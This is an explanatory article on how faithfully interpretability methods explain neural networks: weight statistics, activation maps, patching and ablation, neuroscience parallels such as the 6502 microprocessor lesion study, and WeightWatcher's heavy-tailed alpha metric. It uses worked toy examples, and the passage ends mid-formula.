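# How faithfully weight statistics, activation maps and information-flow tracing explain neural networks

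## What can be measured inside a neural network, and what makes an explanation faithful

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parts. Interpretability research tries to explain how this function turns inputs into outputs. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but training determines what the network computes, so researchers have to study the finished network to find out how it works. Some of their methods summarise the numbers that training has fixed, some map which internal parts respond to which inputs, and some trace the route that information takes from input to output. Many of these methods resemble brain imaging and, like brain imaging, can produce an orderly, convincing picture that has little to do with how the system works.

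### A network small enough to work through by hand

Neural networks consist of layers of units. A unit takes the values of units in the previous layer, multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. Training fixes the weights, so they stay the same for every input. An activation is the value a unit takes while the network processes a particular input, so it varies with the input.

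Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each token's list passes through the whole network, and every component reads the list and adds something to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this running sum the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, compute new quantities from the numbers in one token's list at a time.

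A toy transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward layer reads two numbers and reports how far apart they are. For each position, it keeps a list with three slots: the number at that position, a number fetched from the other position, and the answer. For the input 3, 1, the lists start as (3, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0).

The attention head acts first. It compares a "query" from the second position with a "key" from each position and scores each position by how well the two match, say 10 for the first and 0 for the second. A function called softmax, which raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, converts the scores into shares, here 0.99995 and 0.00005, or roughly 1 and 0. The head copies numbers from each position in those proportions into the "fetched" slot at the second position. This adds (0, 3, 0) to the running sum there, which becomes (1, 3, 0).

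The feed-forward layer has two units. Unit A has a weight of +1 on the fetched number and −1 on the local one, so its total is 3 − 1 = 2. Unit B has the opposite weights, so its total is −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The layer adds both activations into the answer slot, so the running sum becomes (1, 3, 2), and the network outputs the last slot, which is 2. The toy network needs two units because A handles the pairs in which the first number is larger and B handles the rest.

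A real model runs the same steps with far longer lists and many more layers, and its last step gives a score to every token that could come next. If $h_0$ is a token's initial list, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are the amounts that the attention heads and the feed-forward layer of layer $k$ add to it, the final list is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right).$$

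Barez and colleagues leave out a normalisation step, which for any single input amounts roughly to a rescaling. The amount a component adds in the formula doesn't necessarily reflect its full contribution to the output. In the toy example, the head writes nothing into the answer slot, but removing it would lower the output from 2 to 1, because the list would stay at (1, 0, 0), unit A would give 0 and unit B would give 1.

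### What each kind of measurement can answer

Weight statistics require no input, so in principle they can support claims about every input at once. For example, the weights +1 and −1 show that unit A depends only on the difference between the two input numbers, whatever they are. The raw size of a weight is a worse guide, because it can change without affecting the network's answers. Multiplying the weights coming into unit A by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten leaves the answer to every possible pair unchanged, even though the largest weight grows tenfold. On the input 3, 1, A's activation rises from 2 to 20, but its contribution is still 20 × 0.1 = 2. Anyone using a statistic that treats large weights as meaningful has to explain why this rescaling does not matter or correct for it.

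Activation maps instead show which units respond to which inputs. A contrast localiser selects the units that respond more to one set of inputs than to a control set. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the toy network, a contrast localiser that compares descending pairs such as (3, 1) with ascending pairs such as (1, 3) will pick out unit A as a detector of descending order. A probe will predict the order from the two units with perfect accuracy. But the network's output does not depend on the order, and it is still 2 if we swap the activations of A and B by hand. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that a network only represents from information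 that its later steps use, and they point to language models that encode grammatical properties their training task never required.

Heatmaps also count as maps, though they mark parts of the input instead of parts of the network. Many of them measure sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when one piece of the input changes slightly. On the input 3, 1, raising the first number raises the answer by the same amount, and raising the second lowers it. On the input 1, 3, the signs reverse. A heatmap of this sort can therefore be correct about one input and still be a poor basis for general claims about the network.

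Information-flow tracing follows the routes that information takes through a network. In the toy network, the first number passes through the attention head into the fetched slot, then into unit A, and then into the answer. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. Some tracing methods only compare recordings, for instance by measuring how much the activity in one place has in common with the activity in another. Others intervene in the network and measure how the output changes. Ablation removes or neutralises a part, while activation patching replaces an activation with the one recorded on another input.

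Patching is the most informative of these tools, but it can put a network into a state that no input produces. In the toy network, the input 1, 4 sets unit A to 0 and unit B to 3, and the answer is 3. Replacing A's value with 2, its value on the input 3, 1, changes the answer to 5. This shows that unit A influences the answer, but no input makes A and B positive together. Hu and colleagues note that in large models too, the results of patching depend on which replacement the experimenter chooses and how the output is scored.

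In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder to classify what each kind of evidence can support. The lowest rung is association, meaning that A and B occur together. The middle rung is intervention, meaning that changing A changes B. The top rung is counterfactual, meaning that B would have been different on this very input had A been different. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. They place heatmaps, probes and sparse autoencoders on the lowest rung and ablation and patching on the middle one, though the placing of heatmaps is debatable because nudging an input is an intervention of a kind. In their example, a model completes a sentence with the name of the person receiving a gift, and an experimenter patches in the activation of a single attention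 head from a prompt with the names swapped. If the output shifts towards the other name, the head contributes to the behaviour under the tested conditions. This does not show that the head is *the* mechanism, because other parts might produce the same shift.

A measurement is valid if it supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. For example, a probe's accuracy is a valid measure of whether an outside observer can decode a property from the network's activations, but not of whether the network uses that property.

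### Faithful, plausible and merely accurate

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows how the model actually reached its prediction.

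An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using this system make better decisions because they distrust an answer when its heatmap looks silly, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of explanations at all, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. This argument seems right for a large language model, but it does not hold for a network whose mechanism someone has already established, which is one reason such networks are useful.

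Predictive accuracy seems a more objective standard. When an explanation is itself a small program, such as a list of rules, researchers can measure how often its decisions match the network's. This score is called fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the practice to the rarely stated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

The toy network shows that the assumption is false. Suppose a second network keeps the attention head and unit A, drops unit B, doubles A's outgoing weight, and reads its output as the local number minus the fetched number plus the answer slot. On the input 3, 1 it gives 1 − 3 + 4 = 2, and on the input 1, 4 it gives 4 − 1 + 0 = 3. The two networks give the same output for every pair of numbers. But if unit A is ablated in both, the original network outputs 0 on the input 3, 1 and the second outputs −2. The explanation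 "it adds up two one-sided differences" therefore predicts the output of both intact networks perfectly but correctly describes only how the original works. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) make the same point with a supermarket cash register, which could do its sums in decimal, binary or Roman numerals and show the customer the same total.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer, over a stated range of inputs. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) adopt this distinction in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* but object to the layer-by-layer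 comparison. Designers can often spread one computation over several layers or combine several in one, so layer boundaries need not coincide with meaningful steps. They instead require the explanation of each component to be detailed enough to rebuild that component's behaviour within a set tolerance. This stricter requirement also rules out explanations that are true but uninformative, such as "this part is a mathematical function".

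Behavioural faithfulness also depends on which inputs are tested. If a test set contains only descending pairs, subtracting the second number from the first matches the toy on every pair, but it fails on the pair 1, 3. More inputs would expose that error, but no number of inputs would distinguish the two networks above, because their outputs never differ. This is a lack of identifiability, the property that the available evidence fits only one of the candidate explanations.

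Some researchers doubt that these questions should delay practical work. In pragmatic interpretability, researchers measure success on concrete proxy tasks and care less about whether an explanation is true of the network's internals. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will act on familiar inputs. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task gives no indication of when it will carry over to new conditions. The two toy networks support them in at least one respect, since anyone who wants to edit a network or remove something from it needs the explanation that matches its internals.

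Any explanation of a large network simplifies it, so the explanation will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and to report the tasks and inputs for which an explanation holds, but there is no agreed scale for measuring that degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem: researchers estimate it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the verdicts vary across tasks and models. The thesis attributes this to nobody being able to observe a model's decision-making directly. More precisely, anyone with the weights can observe every number in the model but can't read off which of them make up its reasoning.

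### The parallel with brain science, and where it fails

Neuroscientists met most of these difficulties first, with instruments that line up closely with those of interpretability.

| Brain science | Neural networks | Shared question |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram | Weight statistics | Which parts can influence which? |
| Functional MRI contrast | Activation map, contrast localiser | Which parts respond more to one kind of input? |
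| Pattern decoding | Probe | What can an outsider read off the activity? |
| Lesion or temporary silencing | Ablation | What fails when a part is missing? |
| Connectivity analysis | Flow tracing | By which route does information travel? |

A linear probe is essentially the same procedure as multi-voxel pattern analysis, a method for decoding brain scans, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Neuroscience's cautions also apply to neural networks. Biologists have the complete wiring diagram of the small worm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues observe that it was not enough to explain the worm's behavior. They also quote the neuroscientists Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Pamela Douglas on decoding: "Decoding reveals the products, not the process of brain computation". In human vision, for example, researchers can decode an object's category from broad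 stretches of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people sort the objects.

Lesions can make a component look more or less important than it is. Hu and colleagues report that when experimenters suddenly silence a particular song region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing breaks down at once. When they destroy the same region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also upsets the circuits downstream, so the immediate damage overstates what the region itself contributes. In language models, ablating an attention head can instead understate its importance, because later components can partly make up for the loss.

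Redundancy, where several parts can each produce the same behaviour if the others fail, can completely hide a part's role. Experimenters briefly silenced a motor-planning area in one hemisphere of mice preparing a movement, and the area's activity soon returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the pattern did not return before the movement was due. Silencing only one side would have suggested that the interrupted activity hardly mattered.

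The parallel fails because researchers have much more access to an artificial network than to a brain. Functional MRI typically divides the brain into cubes of about 27 cubic millimetres, and each reading averages hundreds of thousands of neurons. In a network, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress, researchers can record every activation exactly, repeat an experiment with identical results, and change any value at any moment. They need the weights to do this, and a company that offers a model only through an online interface withholds them. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026), a neuroscience review, argues that because artificial networks are "fully observable" and "fully malleable", neuroscientists can use them to test whether their experimental tools yield real insight. A well-known study ran a similar test on a microprocessor, whose design engineers already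 understood.

Better access does not make the inferences more reliable. Perfect recordings of unit A would still suggest that it detects descending order. Complete recording also adds a risk, because among millions of activations some will match almost any property by chance. Neuroscientists illustrate this problem with a brain scan of a dead salmon that seemed to show activity. According to He and colleagues, localising a function might also be harder in networks than in brains, because if brains learn through more local rules, they may develop more self-contained modules than artificial networks do in training.

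### Four tests

What the access does allow is checking. Four tests recur in disputes over these methods.

1. Intervene on the network: ablate or patch the part that the explanation singles out, and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.
2. Compare with a random network: run the method on a null model, usually a copy with random weights, in which the claimed structure should be absent.
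3. Make a harmless change: alter the network or the input in a way that leaves behaviour alone, and check that the measure ignores it.
4. Try a known mechanism: apply the method to a system whose workings someone has already established, and see whether it recovers them.

Comparing a trained network with a random one requires choosing what to randomise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists copies of the same architecture with fresh random weights, copies with only some blocks reset, networks trained on shuffled labels, and checkpoints from partway through training. A network with fresh random weights has learned nothing, whereas one trained on shuffled labels may have plenty of structure, though none that reflects the real task.

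The tests also differ in which mistakes they catch. Rescaling unit A tenfold is a harmless change, and the claim that A detects descending order passes this test because A still responds only to descending pairs. Swapping the activations of A and B shows that the claim is mistaken, because the network's answer does not change.

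## A microprocessor analysed with the methods of neuroscience

The best-known test of neuroscience methods on a known mechanism used a computer chip from the 1970s. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, the way neuroscientists would study an unfamiliar animal. They recorded its activity, damaged its parts, ran the standard analyses, and compared the results with what electrical engineers know about the chip.

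### The chip and its three behaviours

An earlier team, Visual6502, had dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out the connections between the microprocessor's 3,510 transistors, which are electrically controlled switches. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and it is accurate enough to run Atari games. Jonas and Kording chose three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". Each behaviour was ten seconds of a game starting up with nobody playing, because the simulation was too slow and lacked the joystick hardware.

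An engineer explains the chip as a hierarchy. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts that carry it out. Registers hold a few numbers, and an arithmetic unit adds them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording think a good analysis would bring a newcomer closer to this description.

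Jonas and Kording began with the wiring diagram. A clustering algorithm sorted the transistors around three registers into types according to their connections. One type stored values in step with the clock, two mostly inverted signals, and another controlled the registers' access to a shared data line. These groups match real roles, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't explain how the parts together run a program. Jonas and Kording still value wiring diagrams, since they could not have simulated the chip without one.

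### Lesions and the "Donkey Kong transistor"

Next they lesioned every transistor in turn. They forced its input high, so that it stayed switched on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Of these lesions, 1,565 had no effect and 1,560 stopped every game. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped exactly one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

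When brain damage abolishes one ability and spares others, neuroscientists often conclude that the damaged part is responsible for that ability. By this logic, the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors, a reading that Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". Donkey Kong does need these transistors, since it fails to start when one of them is stuck on, while the other two games start normally. But this doesn't show that the transistors are there specifically for Donkey Kong.

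Suppose a stuck transistor makes one column of an adder always carry a 1 into the next. A game that never relies on that column during startup will start normally, but one that relies on it once may compute a wrong memory address and stop. The transistor does the same thing in both games, and a fourth game could fail for the same reason, so its label depends on which games the experimenters tested. The same problem arises when ablating an attention head damages one of three test tasks.

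The 1,565 harmless lesions are also hard to interpret. Some of those transistors may do work that isn't needed for any of the games to reach its first frame, and others may already have been on whenever their state affected the result. Forcing transistors off instead might have produced a different list.

A transistor's influence also changes from moment to moment. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) perturbed transistors on the same chip and watched the others for half a clock cycle. Perturbing transistor 452 changed many others at one moment but few or hardly any at two earlier moments.

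### Recording the chip at work

A tuning curve plots how strongly a neuron responds as some property varies, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some of them to a single level of brightness. Yet none of the five example transistors they present is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. They suspect that the tuning reflects different stages of the game, since both the picture and the running code change from stage to stage. The toy network's "detector of descending order" could be misread in a similar way.

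The correlation analysis covered 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent was very poor at predicting how often many of them switched together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in real neurons and often study it to learn how neurons interact. In the chip it comes from simple switches on fixed wires, and it doesn't help identify a register or an adder.

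Local field potentials reflect the combined activity of many neurons near an electrode. Jonas and Kording imitated them by averaging the switching within regions of the chip. Different regions had different rhythms, and the strength of the signal fell with frequency roughly as a power law. Neuroscientists often take such a power law as a sign of self-organised criticality, in which a system keeps itself on the border between order and disorder. The chip's rhythms are by-products of repeated computation, and Jonas and Kording see little reason to call a processor critical. If a chip can produce a power law without being critical, a power law alone is weak evidence that a brain is critical.

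To trace communication between five regions, they used Granger causality. One signal, $X$, "Granger-causes" another, $Y$, if the past of $X$ helps to predict $Y$ better than the past of $Y$ does alone. In the simplest version, the analyst fits two models:

$$Y_t=\sum_{i=1}^{p}a_iY_{t-i}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad Y_t=\sum_{i=1}^{p}a'_iY_{t-i}+\sum_{i=1}^{p}b_iX_{t-i}+\varepsilon'_t.$$

A common score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' error variances, $\ln(\operatorname{var}\varepsilon/\operatorname{var}\varepsilon')$, which is zero if $X$ adds nothing. Jonas and Kording used 20 past steps and a conditional version, which adds the past activity of the other recorded regions to both models so that the score excludes what those regions already predict.

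The resulting map correctly showed the decoder influencing the status bits and the registers influencing the accumulator (the register that collects results). But for Donkey Kong it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Someone without the engineer's knowledge could not have told which links were real.

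Such errors are possible because Granger causality measures prediction. If a clock pulse reaches $X$ one step before it reaches $Y$, then $X$ predicts $Y$ without influencing it, and conditioning on the clock removes the error only if the clock was recorded. Granger causality can also miss a real influence if $Y$'s past already predicts what $X$ will do to it. Researchers have since designed information-flow measures to improve on Granger causality.

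Wang and Kording compared several methods with the effects of actual perturbations. They scored each method by average precision, which is high when the pairs of transistors it ranks first are cause and effect. On Donkey Kong, Granger causality averaged 0.13, the same as plain correlation. In one stretch of the recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal, so random guessing would score around 0.01. A transformer that they trained on pairs with known answers and tested on other transistors reached 0.48. They used the simple pairwise version of Granger causality, so the conditional version might have done better. The transformer needs many known causal pairs from the same kind of system, which are far easier to get from a chip than from a brain.

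The last analysis, dimensionality reduction, compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six time courses. Jonas and Kording compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the time courses followed the two phases of the clock, and one followed the signal that marks whether the processor is reading or writing memory. This was arguably the best result of the study, because the method found real and important signals from the transistor activity alone. But it reveals little about what the chip computes between clock ticks. Jonas and Kording's choices also favoured the method. They report that they chose six time courses because that number was easiest to interpret, and that the matches they present are particularly interpretable ones.

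### Was the test fair?

The games can be criticised as poorly chosen tasks, since starting a video game uses many functions at once. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation, or if they had controlled which code was running. Neuro4ML, an online neuroscience course, suggests studying the chip while a player tries to move left. Jonas and Kording kept the games because neuroscientists can rarely isolate one computation in an animal. Researchers who study language models do not have this limitation, because they can write two prompts that differ by one word. The chip's lesion results are therefore stronger evidence against naive interpretations of lesions than against ablation on well-chosen tasks.

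Another objection is that a chip is not a brain. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that neurons are noisy, slow and massively parallel, that they typically have far more inputs than a transistor, and that they evolved instead of being designed by a small team. They advise scepticism about generalising from one to the other, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it has one kind of component and no noise, and the experimenter has complete access to it. That reply is mostly convincing, but not for every method. They concede, for instance, that tuning curves are arguably better justified in brains, whose areas may be more specialised. The chip also has much less redundancy than a brain, since 44% of single lesions stop every game. The study shows that the methods can mislead even under good conditions, but it can't show how often they mislead neuroscientists.

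*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) objects that the Visual6502 team did reverse-engineer the chip, using finer-grained methods, so patience and better tools can succeed. Jonas and Kording mostly agree, since they blame the approaches in current use. But they started with the team's wiring diagram and simulation, and even with both, the standard analyses did not recover the chip's hierarchy. They think the most obvious help would have come from better theory, because if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for them.

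The remaining objection is that they should have lesioned several parts at once. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, tried this on a network of 19 neurons they had evolved to play Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0 with all eleven of its connections did almost no harm, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion.

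Neuron 0 stands for "no action". An input neuron excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that self-connection, neuron 0 overrides the other actions and the player freezes. Cutting the exciting input as well restores normal play, as does silencing the whole neuron.

To take such combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among contributors. If $v(S)$ is the network's score when only the parts in $S$ are intact, the value of part $i$ is

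$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(S_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\})-v(S_{\pi,i})\right],$$

where $\pi$ runs over all orders in which one could restore the $N$ parts, and $S_{\pi,i}$ contains the parts restored before $i$. By this measure neuron 0 came first. The number of combinations doubles with each added part, so they sampled 1,000 orders. They also concede that the value shows how much a part contributes and leaves open what it computes. On the 6502, then, multiple lesions would probably give a better ranking of transistors for Donkey Kong, but they would still not reveal an adder.

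### Testing the tools on artificial networks

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing neuroscience methods on trained networks rather than on a chip. The networks' units are more like neurons than transistors are, and experimenters have the same complete access to them as to a chip. Lindsay also considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance which algorithm a trained network has learned, because analysts who know the answer may steer towards it without noticing.

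Lindsay would grade a tool by the experiments it leads to. The lowest grade goes to results that nobody can interpret, the next to results that offer some intuition but suggest no experiment, the third to results that suggest a clear experiment, and the highest to results that the experiment confirms. In her example, a network classifies handwritten digits despite noise in the images, and an analysis separates activity related to the digit from activity related to the noise. If the separation is right, removing the noise-related activity should improve the network's accuracy. She wants researchers to choose the tools and networks beforehand and report every result, including failures. A confirmed prediction may still fit more than one explanation, which is a reason to also test tools on networks with planted mechanisms.

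Tuning curves have been poor indicators of how much a unit matters in artificial networks. Lindsay cites several studies in which the selectivity of single units mattered much less for performance than neuroscientists tend to assume, and was sometimes associated with worse performance. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes an image-recognition network in which her team found units that fired only when certain objects were present. When the team traced the flow of information, they found that these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify objects.

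A unit with very weak activation can also contribute a great deal to a network's output, because later steps can amplify its signal. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) lesioned many combinations of units in a small network that predicts a chaotic signal. One unit contributed heavily to the output even though its activation stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007.

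Dimensionality reduction can miss half of what a network does. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that learned to report two properties of its input, one simple and one complex, and made no errors on new examples of either. Just before the output, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variance in activity and the complex one for about 5%. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, therefore showed clear clusters for the simple property and little trace of the complex one. A popular method of comparing two systems, which checks whether they treat the same inputs as similar, also made this kind of network look misleadingly close to one that computed only the simple property. Lampinen and colleagues still think researchers can learn much from such analyses, provided they do not treat variance as a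 measure of importance.

Neuroscientists also rank artificial networks as models of the brain by how well they predict the activity of recorded neurons. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with networks of known design and checked whether the best-scoring candidate had the same design. It did for most layers, but for several layers of three networks, a different design scored higher. A researcher relying on these scores would have mistaken ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, for a network that has them. This happened under ideal conditions, with no noise and the correct design always among the candidates. On a second measure, centered kernel alignment, the correct design always scored highest, though some wrong ones came close.

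*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) tests prediction and mechanism separately, using a simulated zebrafish whose equations are known. It assumes that accurate prediction under a new kind of stimulus is a strong proxy for having the right mechanism. Researchers can check this assumption directly in the simulated fish.

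## Judging a network's quality from statistics of its weights

A network's weights correspond to the microprocessor's wiring diagram, and anyone who downloads an open model has all of them. Some researchers use them to estimate how good a network is without running it. This would be useful because companies often publish a model's weights but not its training data. The best-known tool for this is WeightWatcher, an open-source program by Charles Martin that assigns each layer a number called alpha.

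### From a weight matrix to alpha

A layer's weights form a matrix $W$. The feed-forward layer of the toy network has one row for each unit and one column for each input number:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{\top}W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$ are 4 and 0. Each is the square of the factor by which the layer stretches a change in the input in one direction. If one input rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the layer doubles the length of the change, so the eigenvalue for that direction is 2² = 4. If both inputs rise by 1, the totals of A and B stay the same, so the eigenvalue is 0.

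A real layer has hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues, and WeightWatcher compares them with those of a random matrix. If the entries of a large $N\times M$ matrix are independent random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W/N$ follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution and lie between $\sigma^2(1-\sqrt{M/N})^2$ and $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt{M/N})^2$. For a square matrix, the range is 0 to $4\sigma^2$. An untrained layer should fit this distribution, so it serves as a null model. Training usually pushes some eigenvalues far beyond the upper edge, which gives the layer's eigenvalue distribution a long tail.

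The program then fits a power law to the tail, so that the density of eigenvalues at $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. It tries different starting points $\lambda_{\min}$ for the tail and keeps the one where the fitted curve is closest to the data. With $n$ eigenvalues in the tail, the standard estimate is

$$\hat\alpha=1+\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

For a tail of four eigenvalues, 1, 2, 4 and 8, the logarithms add up to 4.16, so alpha is 1 + 4/4.16, or about 1.96. A low alpha means a heavy tail. If alpha is 2, one in ten of the tail's eigenvalues is more than ten times $\lambda_{\min}$, and if alpha is 6, only one in 100,000 is.

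Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, explain how to read the result. Above 5 or 6, the layer is close to random and has learned little. Between 2 and about 6, it has learned useful correlations, and 2 is ideal. Below 2, it has overfitted, adapting to its training examples in ways that do not carry over to new ones. *SETOL* (2025) derives these measures from statistical mechanics and random matrix theory, in what it calls a semi-empirical theory.

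Martin, Tongsu Peng and Michael Mahoney provided the first large body of evidence in 2021, when they analysed hundreds of published vision and language models. They averaged several measures over each model's layers, including norms (the overall size of the weights) and scores that combine size with alpha. Within families of related models, these averages correlated with the accuracy the models' developers reported. Most layers of well-trained models had an alpha between 2 and 6. Other researchers have since used alpha to decide which layers to prune, how fast each layer should learn and when to stop training.

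### Grokking, label noise and Simpson's paradox

Published models differ in many ways at once, so controlled experiments show more clearly what changes alpha. Prakash and Martin studied grokking, in which a network soon fits its training data perfectly but does badly on new examples for a long time, then improves abruptly. They trained a small network on part of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for ten million steps, far longer than usual. Test accuracy peaked at around a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The average alpha of two layers was 4.0 before grokking, 2.9 at the peak and 1.1 after the fall.

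Training accuracy can't distinguish the early phase from the late one. According to Prakash and Martin, the overall size of the weights and three other measures from earlier work on grokking can't either. But they treat alpha as only a secondary signal. For their main one, they shuffle the entries of $W$ and recompute the eigenvalues. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the weights, so the eigenvalues should fit the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. If a few weights have become extremely large, however, they produce a very large eigenvalue wherever they land. Prakash and Martin call such eigenvalues correlation traps, and many appeared as the network collapsed.

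Alpha was less helpful in a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). The heavy tail took up almost the whole spectrum, which made alpha hard to estimate, and alpha rose instead of falling during the late collapse. Someone who knew only the rule "below 2 is overfitted" would have misread that network.

In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026) trained small networks on MNIST with 21 levels of label noise, from entirely correct labels to entirely random ones, and used the alpha of a middle layer to predict accuracy on clean test images. When he predicted accuracy at each noise level from the other 20, alpha accounted for 98.4% of the variation, compared with 14.9% for the best of the norms. In a related test on photographs, a detector calibrated on artificial noise estimated the share of human labelling errors to within 3 percentage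 points when about 9% of labels were wrong, and to within 9 points when about 40% were.

In Loftus's experiments, memorisation raised alpha. In the first layer, alpha was 2.1 after training on real labels and 3.5 after training on shuffled ones. Loftus suggests that real labels share a structure that a few strong directions can capture, whereas random labels force the network to spread its changes over many directions. He estimates alpha from a fixed share of the eigenvalues, so his values are not directly comparable with WeightWatcher's range. But alpha moved in the opposite direction in Prakash and Martin's digit network, which had an unusually low alpha when it stopped generalising. Both networks had perfect or near-perfect training accuracy and did badly on new images.

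The near-perfect prediction also depended on changing only one thing. When Loftus kept the labels clean and instead varied width, depth, learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) across 180 configurations, alpha accounted for only 16.7% of the variation in accuracy, and the total size of the weights for 21.9%. Accuracies ranged from 91.1% to 98.6%, so there was less variation to predict. But Loftus reports that prediction also failed on the photographs, where accuracies ranged more widely, from 62.7% to 78.8%.

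When networks differ in several ways at once, a statistic can rank them in the wrong order. This can happen through Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose three shallow networks have alphas of 3, 4 and 5 and accuracies of 80%, 78% and 76%, while three deep ones have alphas of 5, 6 and 7 and accuracies of 90%, 88% and 86%. Within each group, networks with lower alphas are more accurate, but across all six, accuracy tends to rise with alpha. Martin and Mahoney found a paradox of this kind in the entries to a deep-learning contest, where, as Loftus summarises it, measures of the spectrum's shape (such as alpha) and of its scale (such as norms) disagreed. Someone comparing two unrelated models by alpha usually doesn't know which groups they belong to.

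### A score derived from Bayesian statistics

Wilson, Hodgkinson, Mahoney and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, try to give such statistics a firmer basis. They divide a network into its final layer and the layers before it, which turn an input into a list of features. Bayesian statistics can grade these features by the probability of the correct training answers, averaged over all the final layers one might attach. The negative logarithm of this probability is the free energy, so a lower value means better features.

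Computing it normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues assume that the network fits its training answers exactly and does so with the smallest possible final-layer weights. Those weights then contain everything the formula needs, apart from terms that are equal for all models trained on the same data. If the final layer has $m$ outputs and its $W^{\top}W$ has eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$, the score is

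$$F=\frac{r}{2m}\sum_i\lambda_i-\frac{1}{2m}\sum_i\ln\lambda_i+\frac12\ln\frac{2\pi}{r},$$

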